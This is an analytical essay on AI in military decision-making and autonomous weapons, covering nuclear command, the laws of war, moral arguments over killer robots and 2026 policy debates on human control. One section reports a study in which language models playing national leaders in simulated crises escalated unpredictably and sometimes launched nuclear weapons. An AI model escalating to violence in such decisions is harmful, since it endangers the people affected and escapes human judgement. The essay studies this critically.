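In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had already said that AI should not be "making the decisions about how and when a nuclear weapon is used", as quoted in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's history of the 1980 alarms. The joint statement was not a treaty and provided for no inspections, and Biden left office two months later. Russia was not part of it. Also in November 2024, Russia revised its nuclear doctrine, which allows nuclear use after "reliable data" on a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that this may be meant to keep enemies uncertain and doesn't prove that Russia would launch before any warhead landed.

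These promises cover the decision but not the information behind it. A president could make the final choice after reading a confident summary that software had written from bad data. In 1980, officers could telephone NORAD and ask what its sensors showed. If an AI system had produced the assessment, the people at NORAD might not have known how it reached its conclusion either, according to Podvig's website. A stronger commitment would therefore require that leaders receive sensor readings that haven't passed through the same software.

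### Crises played by language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues also let five language models play the leaders in simulated crises. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional countries and chose their actions from a list that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, while another model described the consequences. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

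This is a good reason not to put such a model in charge of a country. It is weaker evidence about real command, because the models had no ambiguous radar data to assess and no officers who might refuse an order, and their list of options included a nuclear strike. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently. Armies are more likely to use a model to summarise warnings than to replace a president. Researchers could test that use by giving duty officers the contradictory displays of June 1980, with and without a model's summary, and measuring how long each group takes to dismiss the alarm.

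## Can a machine's decision to kill be lawful or moral?

A machine's attack can be lawful if the people who launch it can foresee well enough what it will hit. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles usually meets that condition. The law is much harder to follow when the target is a person, because fighters may surrender, be wounded or stand next to civilians. Some moral objections concern who answers for a machine's mistakes, and others would apply even if it made none.

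### The wounded man beside the car

International humanitarian law places three main duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means taking steps to check the target and reduce harm to civilians. All three appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

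Suppose an armed drone is circling over a village road. A fighter lies beside a parked car, bleeding, with one arm raised and a rifle within reach. The car belongs to a local family, and someone may be inside.

Software that correctly labels the man as a fighter has met only part of the rule of distinction. The protocol also forbids attacks on a fighter who clearly shows that he wants to surrender, or whose wounds leave him unable to defend himself, as long as he does nothing hostile and doesn't try to escape. The man's raised arm could mean surrender, a call for help or an attempt to shade his eyes. Developers could train software to recognise surrender, and it might do well with a man who drops his rifle and stands facing the camera, but a raised arm is much weaker evidence. A soldier could misread him too, but could also shout to him and see how he responds.

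Proportionality depends on things the drone cannot see. Stopping the man may have great military value if he is directing artillery by radio, but it has very little if he is alone and out of ammunition. The harm to civilians depends on who is in the car. The law does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

A machine might do best at taking precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. The drone could look through the car's far window, or wait for the man to crawl away from it, without risking anyone's life. But a small drone may have only a few minutes of battery left. If jamming has cut its radio link, nobody can call off the attack, so the software itself would have to recognise the reason to stop.

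### What people can settle before launch

A commander can avoid many of these judgements by limiting where, when and against what a weapon may act. The commander could send the same drone to attack only tanks, on one stretch of road, for half an hour. The drone would not need to assess the wounded man. If two civilian cars an hour use the road, the commander can expect one during the mission, compared with 48 in a day. The half-hour estimate is also more reliable, because a battle may change the traffic by evening. Before launch, the commander can weigh the value of the tanks against the risk to that one car.

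A fixed rule can also replace some of the weighing. To follow the rule "Never fire if a possible civilian is within 50 metres", the software only has to classify people and measure distances. This rule would often be stricter than the law, which permits some civilian deaths, so the army would have to pass up some lawful targets. To attack those, it would have to program in how much civilian harm each kind of target justifies, but a target's value can change within hours.

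GIGA (2026), a German research institute, suggests that a demilitarised zone is a relatively simple setting for autonomous weapons, a front line is harder and a city is hardest. This order makes sense for telling fighters from civilians, but an area without civilians can still contain people who are surrendering. North Korean soldiers have defected across the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, and a weapon that treated everyone there as hostile might have killed them.

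Restricting targets to objects helps more but does not fully solve the problem. A tank's crew may climb out with their hands up just as the drone arrives, and a weapon that recognises only the tank will attack anyway, as might a distant human gunner.

These limits also depend on the weapon behaving as it did in tests. States that have joined the protocol must review the legality of new weapons. GIGA argues that this review is meaningless for "online learning" systems, which keep changing while in use. That is a good reason not to use such systems, but it doesn't count against all autonomous weapons, because developers can stop the learning before release. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that objections to one military system don't always apply to another, and that the context and limits of use usually matter more than the system itself. The drone in the example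 could lawfully attack a tank on an empty road, then break the law five minutes later by attacking the man beside the car.

### Does the law need new rules?

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest by target, place, duration and situation. It argues that the legal duties belong to people, who cannot carry them out if they don't know what the weapon will attack. The ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general have jointly called for effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation", according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*.

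The United States has argued at the UN talks that existing law is enough, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). American delegates say the law already demands human judgement in distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that a fixed standard of control would ignore real differences between weapons. For example, a ship defending itself against drones may need less human input than a drone hunting for targets in a city. JURIST quotes the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who sees no rules that "necessarily preclude a degree of reliance on machines".

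Both sides hold people responsible for attacks, and neither wants to ban guns that shoot down missiles. They disagree about whether general duties will restrain a commander who believes he has thought about the mission enough. The ICRC's rule would forbid sending an autonomous drone to attack the wounded man, while under existing law a prosecutor might have to show after the man's death that the commander should have foreseen the mistake.

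The ICRC's rule would also forbid some attacks that a machine might carry out lawfully, such as one on soldiers firing from an isolated trench. That restriction seems justified in towns, where the mistakes would mostly kill civilians, but it is harder to judge at the front. The Lieber article itself expresses doubts about the American approach, warning that without stronger safeguards, the flexible standard may become "more formal than substantive".

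### Arkin's case for robots that obey the law

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that robots may eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. His argument rests on three empirical premises:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war.
2. They often do so because of fear, anger, revenge or the need to protect themselves, none of which a robot has to have.
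3. Engineers can build robots that recognise people and apply the law well enough that they won't make more mistakes than they prevent.

If all three are true, using the robots would save civilians.

For the first premise, Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

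The survey's findings, which Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls "staggering", are disturbing, but they don't measure unlawful killing. "Mistreatment" in the survey meant unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking somebody, which an armed drone is unlikely to do. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam in which a third of the men in moderate combat had seen atrocities or taken part in killing noncombatants. That figure combines witnesses with participants, so it doesn't give a rate of killing either. The first premise is probably true, but engineers cannot use these surveys to determine how low a robot's error rate would have to be.

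Good evidence supports part of the second premise. In the 2006 survey, troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. Self-protection matters too. A soldier ten metres from the wounded man may shoot because he fears the rifle, while a drone could wait because only the machine would be at risk. Arkin adds that robots need not distort evidence to fit existing beliefs. One explanation of the Vincennes disaster is that an operator did this.

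But Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians includes several that have little to do with soldiers' fear, such as punishing a population, "ethnic or racial cleansing" and military usefulness. A government with those aims could program robots to carry them out, without the risk that soldiers would refuse. Arkin cites a claim from the Second World War that only 15 percent of the American soldiers interviewed had fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80 percent had the chance. Historians have questioned the figure. If it is roughly right, the reluctance to kill that Arkin treats as a military weakness is also a restraint that robots would lack.

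The third premise is the least certain. Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed, and he listed unsolved problems, including how to distinguish combatants from noncombatants and how to turn the law into a form a machine can use. Software has improved greatly since then, but there is still no good public evidence that it can tell fighters from civilians better than people can.

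Dakota Digital Academy's article defends Arkin on the grounds that a robot only has to do better than the average soldier. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it leaves out the option of a remote human operator. Like a robot, a remote operator has good sensors and no need for self-defence, and software could warn the operator when a target may be surrendering. Arkin replies in part that people who kill from far away may stop thinking of their victims as human. Even so, most of the benefits he describes come from keeping soldiers out of danger and giving them better information, both of which are possible with a person still making the decision.

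### Who answers for the dead?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned or misidentified them. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge instead, and argues as follows:

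1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot fairly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise on moral and practical grounds. Enemies are owed the minimal respect of having someone answer for the decision to kill them, and their relatives are entitled to know who made it and why. Courts also cannot punish or deter war crimes if they can't identify anyone to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that nobody will be to blame for some accidental deaths, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

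Programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army took on the risk. And the more the machine learns from experience, the less its behaviour reflects what they wrote. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow accepts blaming the commander when the weapon is an existing one, just as an officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for shells that land off target. He rejects this for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders influence its choice without determining it. Punishing the commander would then be unfair, even though it would ensure that someone answered for the dead.

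The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way people would take seriously. He doubts that machines ever will. If they did, they would count morally as people, and sending them to die in place of soldiers would no longer spare anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the possibility more seriously, but switching off one of today's drones as punishment would satisfy few bereaved families.

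The argument covers only machines whose actions come from something like their own beliefs and goals, which is fewer weapons than people who cite it often suppose. A radar-hunting Harpy doesn't qualify, and the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia doesn't seem to either. Arkin's robots may not qualify, since Arkin says he doesn't use "autonomy" to mean free will. However, Sparrow thinks a version of the problem also arises when a pilot makes the final decision but relies on software that misidentifies which aircraft are hostile. That version applies to much of the targeting software in use today.

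### Can the commander answer for the machine?

Military law already makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine, called command responsibility, doesn't fit machines well because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime. A court could more easily judge the commander's own decision to launch. An officer who knows that a drone can't recognise surrender, and sends it after people who are surrendering, has behaved recklessly whether or not the drone counts as a subordinate. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of other doctrines that courts might use.

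MacIntosh (2017) argues that sending a robot is ethically not very different from sending a soldier, or even sending a lawyer into a trial. In each case people delegate a task to someone or something they don't directly control, which law and morality already regulate. He makes an exception for the limits of what robots can do at a given time, and that exception is large when the task is recognising surrender. His argument still helps locate the commander's fault, which lies in the decision to give the robot a choice that, as Sparrow rightly says, the commander doesn't control.

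Other writers would divide the responsibility among several people. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) says the operator would be liable in some cases and a defence contractor in others. GIGA argues instead that spreading responsibility across many people creates an "accountability void", because none of them understands or controls the system well enough to bear the blame.

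GIGA's conclusion doesn't automatically follow, because if a programmer hid a fault and a general ignored a warning, both are to blame rather than no one. But it realistically describes what investigators may face, because each person can point to another's part in the decision, and the records that would settle the matter are usually secret.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees to answer for whatever the robots do. This partly answers Sparrow's objection, because punishing someone who volunteered is less unfair. A general facing prison for a drone's mistakes might also use drones more carefully. But a dead man's family still wouldn't know why the machine killed him, which Sparrow says they are entitled to know.

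### Simpson and Müller's reply

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make choices but cannot take full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller think Kony is undoubtedly responsible for the people those children killed. Giving a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, as is handing car keys to an unsupervised learner. They conclude that if a robot is nearly but not fully competent, those who deploy it are responsible for its unjust killings.

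They then treat robots like other engineered systems. A bridge has what they call a tolerance level, which is how reliable it ought to be. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because somebody drove a seven-ton truck over it when it was marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building every bridge to survive such a flood would waste money that could do more good elsewhere.

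Public authorities would set how reliable the weapons must be, engineers would build them to that standard, and commanders would use them only within the stated limits. If they all did so and a robot still killed a civilian, perhaps nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller therefore accept a gap in blame as permissible if the robots put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows.

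The first condition is meant to prevent an army from protecting its own soldiers at the expense of foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller explain it with an imaginary population of 20 million people, each facing a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 deaths are expected. One policy would cut the expected deaths to 11, but only by raising a million people's risk fivefold, to 1 in 100,000. They consider that objectionable, since those people would bear more danger for the benefit of others. Another policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, so that everyone would be safer and 10 deaths would be expected. They argue that good enough robots would resemble this second policy, with the army's soldiers in the half that faces no risk.

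The comparison works only if the robots reduce the risk to each group of civilians, not just the average risk. In a 2023 statement quoted by JURIST, the State of Palestine warned that a weapon might "associate all military-aged males with combatancy". Such a weapon could make women and children much safer and reduce civilian deaths overall, while putting young men in more danger than human soldiers would. It would then resemble the policy that Simpson and Müller reject.

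Checking whether a weapon met the standard would also be hard. Simpson and Müller compare weapons to a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. Only the overall rate, not a single case, can show whether the drug is acceptable. They imagine a standard that allows robots to attack one noncombatant for every 100 combatants. At that rate, three such mistakes would be expected in attacks on 300 combatants. If investigators found six, the weapon might be twice as dangerous as allowed, but if the mistakes were independent, a weapon that just met the standard would still make at least six about 8 percent of the time. Outsiders would need full records of hundreds of attacks, including reliable findings about who the dead were, and armies rarely publish anything close to that.

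Simpson and Müller's reply defeats Sparrow's claim that nobody could fairly be held responsible, at least for the kinds of weapon armies are likely to build soon. Two problems remain. Some victims' families will learn that everyone followed the rules and nobody is to blame, although that also happens when a human pilot makes an honest mistake, and the state may still owe them compensation. The more serious problem is that a system of tests, limits and blame protects civilians only if somebody outside the army can find out when the army breaks the rules.

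### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) presents two arguments against letting a machine decide whom to kill. Both are meant to hold however good the technology becomes, and even if somebody always answered for the machine's mistakes.

The first argument is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce that judgement to rules, and they can't. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out this argument and quotes the philosopher John McDowell, who thought that any moral code, however subtle, would eventually give an answer that struck people as wrong. For example, a drone programmed to "spare anyone who raises a hand" would spare a man who has raised his hand to throw a grenade.

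The blog replies that a machine could learn from large numbers of examples instead of following a list of moral principles. The Gradient likewise says the argument relies on an outdated picture of AI. This reply has become stronger since 2015, because modern language models can respond sensibly to moral cases nobody wrote a rule for. That ability doesn't show that they will judge correctly in war, and a system trained on examples may fail in ways its developers can't predict. But better technology might remove these doubts about reliability, and Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would hold however much the technology improved.

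Their other argument comes closer to that. They imagine a racist soldier who fights on the just side of a war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He kills only lawful targets, yet something still seems wrong with what he does. They think it also seems wrong to send a soldier who feels nothing about killing. An autonomous weapon resembles the second soldier because it cannot act for moral reasons, even when it does what morality requires.

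*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) answers that real soldiers don't always act for good reasons either, and argues that a weapon that can't have bad reasons may be morally preferable to soldiers who are only likely to have good ones. The example of the racist soldier supports this reply as much as the original argument, since much of what disturbs people about him is his hatred, which a drone doesn't have.

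It is also unclear why the weapon needs its own reasons. Nobody expects a rifle to have reasons, because the person who fires it has them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both Purves and colleagues' argument and Sparrow's, and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. If the weapon isn't a moral agent, the reasons that matter are those of the people who built and sent it. If it is a moral agent, it may be able to have reasons. Purves and colleagues' argument requires a machine that makes a real decision but cannot have reasons for it, and it is doubtful that any machine fits that description.

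They accept that their objection could be outweighed if the machines made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a human soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 percent of the time. In 100 attacks, choosing the soldier would mean 15 more wrong targets, and hardly anyone would think the soldier's better reasons justified that.

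The argument oddly implies that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, because only the smarter mine chooses whom to kill. Purves and colleagues concede this, and agree that the smarter mine would be better in other ways. But it is hard to see how its lack of moral reasons wrongs a child who steps on it and is spared.

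### Death by machine and human dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a person must make the decision to kill, because only a person can consider what a human life is worth. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised a similar concern. On this view, a machine that kills a man because he matches a profile treats him as an object. He can't appeal to the machine's humanity, as he might to a soldier's. The objection would apply even if the machine never misidentified anyone, because a lawful target has dignity too.

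Artillery and bombing pose a serious difficulty for this argument. A gun crew shelling a map reference usually never sees the people there, and a shell or bomb can't consider what anyone's life is worth or accept a wounded man's surrender. Purves and colleagues note that bombing, a widely accepted practice, often gives people no chance to surrender. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a person or a machine kills a combatant. They ask whether the usual concerns also apply to long-distance weapons that people guide.

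Someone who believes in the dignity objection could consistently condemn artillery as well, but it would then be an argument against most modern warfare. They could instead say that the artillery commander at least thought about the people at the target and had reasons to attack them. But a commander who sends an autonomous drone against a trench can do that too, perhaps with better information about who is there.

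A more promising answer is that the drone, unlike a shell, sorts people, and kills this particular man because software matched him to a description. This difference is real and may explain why the idea disturbs people. But soldiers also shoot at a uniform without knowing anything else about the man wearing it. Sorting people is also what would allow the drone to spare him. A drone that can recognise surrender gives a surrendering man some chance of survival, which a shell already falling does not, so it would be strange if this ability made the weapon less respectful of people.

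The dignity objection is stronger when a person could easily have looked at the target. If an operator is already watching the video and the army lets software decide because that is quicker, the army has shown less concern for the person targeted than it could have. This gives armies a reason to use human judgement where it is available. Armies most want autonomy when jamming has cut the link to the operator, and in that case the objection gives them much less reason to prefer unguided shells to autonomous drones.

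In *Robots and respect*, published nine years after his first paper on the question, Sparrow (2016) accepted that autonomous weapons could be ethical in some limited roles against particular kinds of target, but thought this unlikely for weapons used against infantry in cities. In a reply to critics that year, *Robots as “Evil Means”*, he pointed out that even anti-personnel mines can be used defensively in marked areas fenced off from civilians. He still concluded that the argument from respect, though weaker than some critics had claimed, was strong enough to support a ban. That conclusion is hard to defend on dignity alone, given what armies may lawfully do with artillery, but it is easier to defend for weapons that target people in towns, where the doubts about surrender, civilians and missing records also apply.

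## What human control do states and companies require?

Most standards that states have adopted or proposed require some form of human judgment or control but leave open whether a person must choose each target. In Ukraine, however, officials reportedly insist that a person confirm every target. Companies can also set limits. The American AI developer Anthropic tried to do so in 2026, and the Pentagon responded by excluding it from defence work.

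Suppose a commander wants to send a drone to destroy tanks along ten kilometres of road, and expects jamming to cut its radio link on the way. Once the link was cut, software would choose the tanks and nobody could call the drone back. Whether the commander may send it depends on a few words in the applicable standard.

### "Meaningful human control"

Many states and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control". In ordinary speech, people control a machine if they can direct it and stop it. If a commander can direct a drone before launch but can't stop it later, whether this meets the requirement depends on whether that much control is "meaningful".

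Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argues that the word "control" is too vague to settle this. Some supporters of a total ban take it to mean that a person must keep a hand on the trigger, in which case the commander couldn't send the drone. Others think an engineer exercises some of the control by writing the targeting software, which would permit almost any weapon. The norms that states have been discussing fall between these views and would require a way to intervene and a chain of command that answers for mistakes. Holland Michel objects that an army could have both and still rely on "a kill-switch that you'll never touch".

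He proposes "mindful human control" instead, which would require the user to be present, conscious and undistracted. For example, the controls might make an operator check other sources for signs of civilians near the target before approving an attack. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has made a similar proposal, "meaningful human deliberation".

Holland Michel is right that "meaningful" is vague, but "mindful" mostly solves a different problem. It would help with an officer who approves a list of names too quickly. It gives less guidance about the jammed drone, because the commander could think carefully before launch and still have no part in the attack twenty minutes later. Investigators would also find it harder to establish whether an officer was mindful than whether a kill switch worked. Holland Michel writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, so the standard would be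 hard to apply to a ship's crew with 14 seconds to stop a missile.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American standard instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment is a mental act, so the commander can complete it before launch by considering the tanks' military value, who else uses the road and how well the software recognises tanks in this weather. Because "the use of force" refers to the attack as a whole, the commander need not judge each tank.

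The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to the Lieber Institute, American diplomats say that the right level varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A commander could therefore probably send the drone if the weapon had passed its reviews and the risk to civilians was low. The Lieber article adds that, in practice, commanders and operators must be able to override the system "when necessary". Read strictly, that would rule out a drone with no radio link, but the phrase itself doesn't require that.

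### "Context-appropriate human judgment and control"

The draft text in the UN talks on autonomous weapons combines the two ideas in "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A commander who has thought carefully but can't influence the weapon has therefore met only half of the requirement. "Context-appropriate" relaxes the requirement in some settings. On an empty road, strict limits on the area, time and type of target might count as enough control, but in a town the commander would probably need a working link to the weapon.

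Several states want the requirement for human control to cover the weapon's whole life, from design to use. It would then apply to the engineers who decide what the software treats as a tank. It could also let a commander claim that enough control was exercised earlier, which is the loose reading that Holland Michel criticizes.

In March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard that used one of these two phrases. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Under that wording, the commander would have to be honest and careful but would not need a way to stop the drone. It would also be hard to prove after an attack that the commander had not acted in good faith.

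All three standards contain a vague adjective, so states could sign any of them and still disagree about particular weapons. The main difference is whether a standard requires "control" or "judgment", because only "control" gives people a reason to ask how the commander could have stopped the attack.

### Directive 3000.09

The American phrase comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current one in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including those aboard crewed armed vehicles and aircraft.

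The directive sets procedures for autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review such a weapon before anyone develops or deploys it, unless it meets specific exemptions, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, and lawyers must review it. Michael Horowitz, who also ran the aircraft-recognition experiment with Lauren Kahn, was a Pentagon policy official when the 2023 version came out. He told Breaking Defense and other reporters at the time that the directive does not ban any particular weapon.

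The directive requires commanders and operators to use "appropriate care" and to comply with the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Most of the work therefore happens before the commander receives the weapon, which is sensible because nobody can test software properly during a battle. But the commander then depends on the battle resembling the tests, which it did not at Dhahran or in the 2003 shootdowns.

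### Did the directive change in 2026?

A government can rewrite its own directive quickly. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published an update since then, so the 2023 version is the latest known. It may have issued a new one quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine, which it revised two months before the memorandum without telling the public. NDTV carried the first report of those changes. The revised doctrine states that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

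When the changes came out, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That promise is stricter than the directive, which has never required a person in the loop. But it was a statement to the press, and it left the Pentagon free to choose which decisions count as critical.

U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn against a rushed update. He said the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, allow people to end an attack and resist enemy interference. He feared that weaker reviews would cause more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that if an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick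 a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians there. He asked Hegseth for answers by 26 June.

Others would like the update to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, and that the definitions should reflect this. A program like the Maven Smart System might then need the kind of senior review that an autonomous drone gets. This would close a gap, but it would also make the queue for review much longer, and officials would have to decide which of the many programs that handle intelligence count as selecting targets.

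The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for a U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want to send the president a choice of commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

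### Britain reconsiders

British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, as Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports. The Ministry of Defence has also said it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon.

Britain's defence ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it thought them out of date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. By June, officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. One told the *Financial Times* that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, suggested that people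 might have to be removed from the decision in exceptional circumstances.

The official's argument is weaker than it sounds. An enemy's indifference to human control doesn't make a British weapon any better at recognising civilians, and the law of armed conflict binds an army whatever its enemy does. Jamming is a better reason for autonomy because it can cut off the operator, but it can also make autonomous weapons more dangerous. In May a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, and TecnoAndroid reports that Russian jamming may have disrupted its autonomous systems.

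Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister during the review, and his government has promoted military AI energetically. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), the government signed an agreement in August that lets Britain train its systems on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. The article calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use these systems.

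Britain's official wording has not changed so far. The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons with context-appropriate human involvement and that people must remain responsible for the use of force, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. But "involvement" is the weakest term in these standards. A commander who chooses the road and the half-hour in which to attack is involved even if software chooses every tank. Britain could therefore let machines choose targets without changing its published policy.

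### The talks in Geneva

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Formal talks among government experts began in 2017. In 2019 they agreed on eleven principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies in full and that people remain responsible for decisions about using the weapons.

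The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The group's latest mandate, which ran until the end of 2026, reflected this by letting the experts discuss what a document might contain without settling whether it would be a treaty. Their task, as quoted by SIPRI, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They met again at the start of September, when Human Rights Watch (2026) addressed them, and reportedly agreed on a set of elements.

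A conference to review the whole convention, which ended in the early hours of 21 November, then gave the experts a new two-year mandate. They are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to A News. They must also consider how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and whether it needs developing.

The talks have moved forward a little, because the new mandate is for an instrument rather than elements of one. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, but states have not yet decided whether to write one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. Both reactions are reasonable,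 though the new mandate, like the last one, sets a deadline and leaves the hardest question for later.

### Who wants what

Russia has long argued that existing law is enough, and it voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. China and Israel abstained, and Israel has also relied on existing law in the talks. In 2018 China proposed banning fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off and that kill indiscriminately. The tank-hunting drone in the example would fall outside that definition if it had an off switch.

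None of these states blocked the November mandate, and neither did the United States. This is weak evidence that they would accept a treaty, because the mandate leaves the legal form open and so commits them to very little. Britain also joined the consensus, although it had previously considered existing law sufficient.

Support for a treaty is much broader outside this group. In October 2026, according to the ICRC, 163 of the UN's 193 members backed a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, its disarmament committee, that called for negotiating an instrument. SIPRI counts 127 parties to the CCW, so at least 36 of the 163 are not full participants in the talks they were urging forward.

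The number may overstate support for a treaty. The ICRC describes the call as one for "an instrument", and some states may have supported it while hoping for something short of a treaty. A vote in the General Assembly also commits a government to less than ratifying limits on its own army would. Still, the figure shows that most of the world's governments want new rules of some kind.

The supporters could take the matter from the CCW, where the large military powers can block any decision, to the General Assembly. The Assembly can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority, so the supporters could move faster there, and neither Russia nor the United States could block a decision alone. But either country could refuse to join the resulting treaty, and SIPRI warns that any agreement would have limited effect without the large military powers.

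### Is a binding treaty worth having?

The case for a treaty has grown stronger since June, when one American memorandum ordered a rewrite of the directive in 90 days. A national policy protects civilians only as long as the government wants to keep it. A treaty is harder to change and binds all its members, so an army that keeps people in control worries less that other members will gain an advantage by removing human control.

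A treaty could also replace vague phrases like "meaningful human control" with specific limits, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A commander can follow that ban without first deciding what "meaningful" means.

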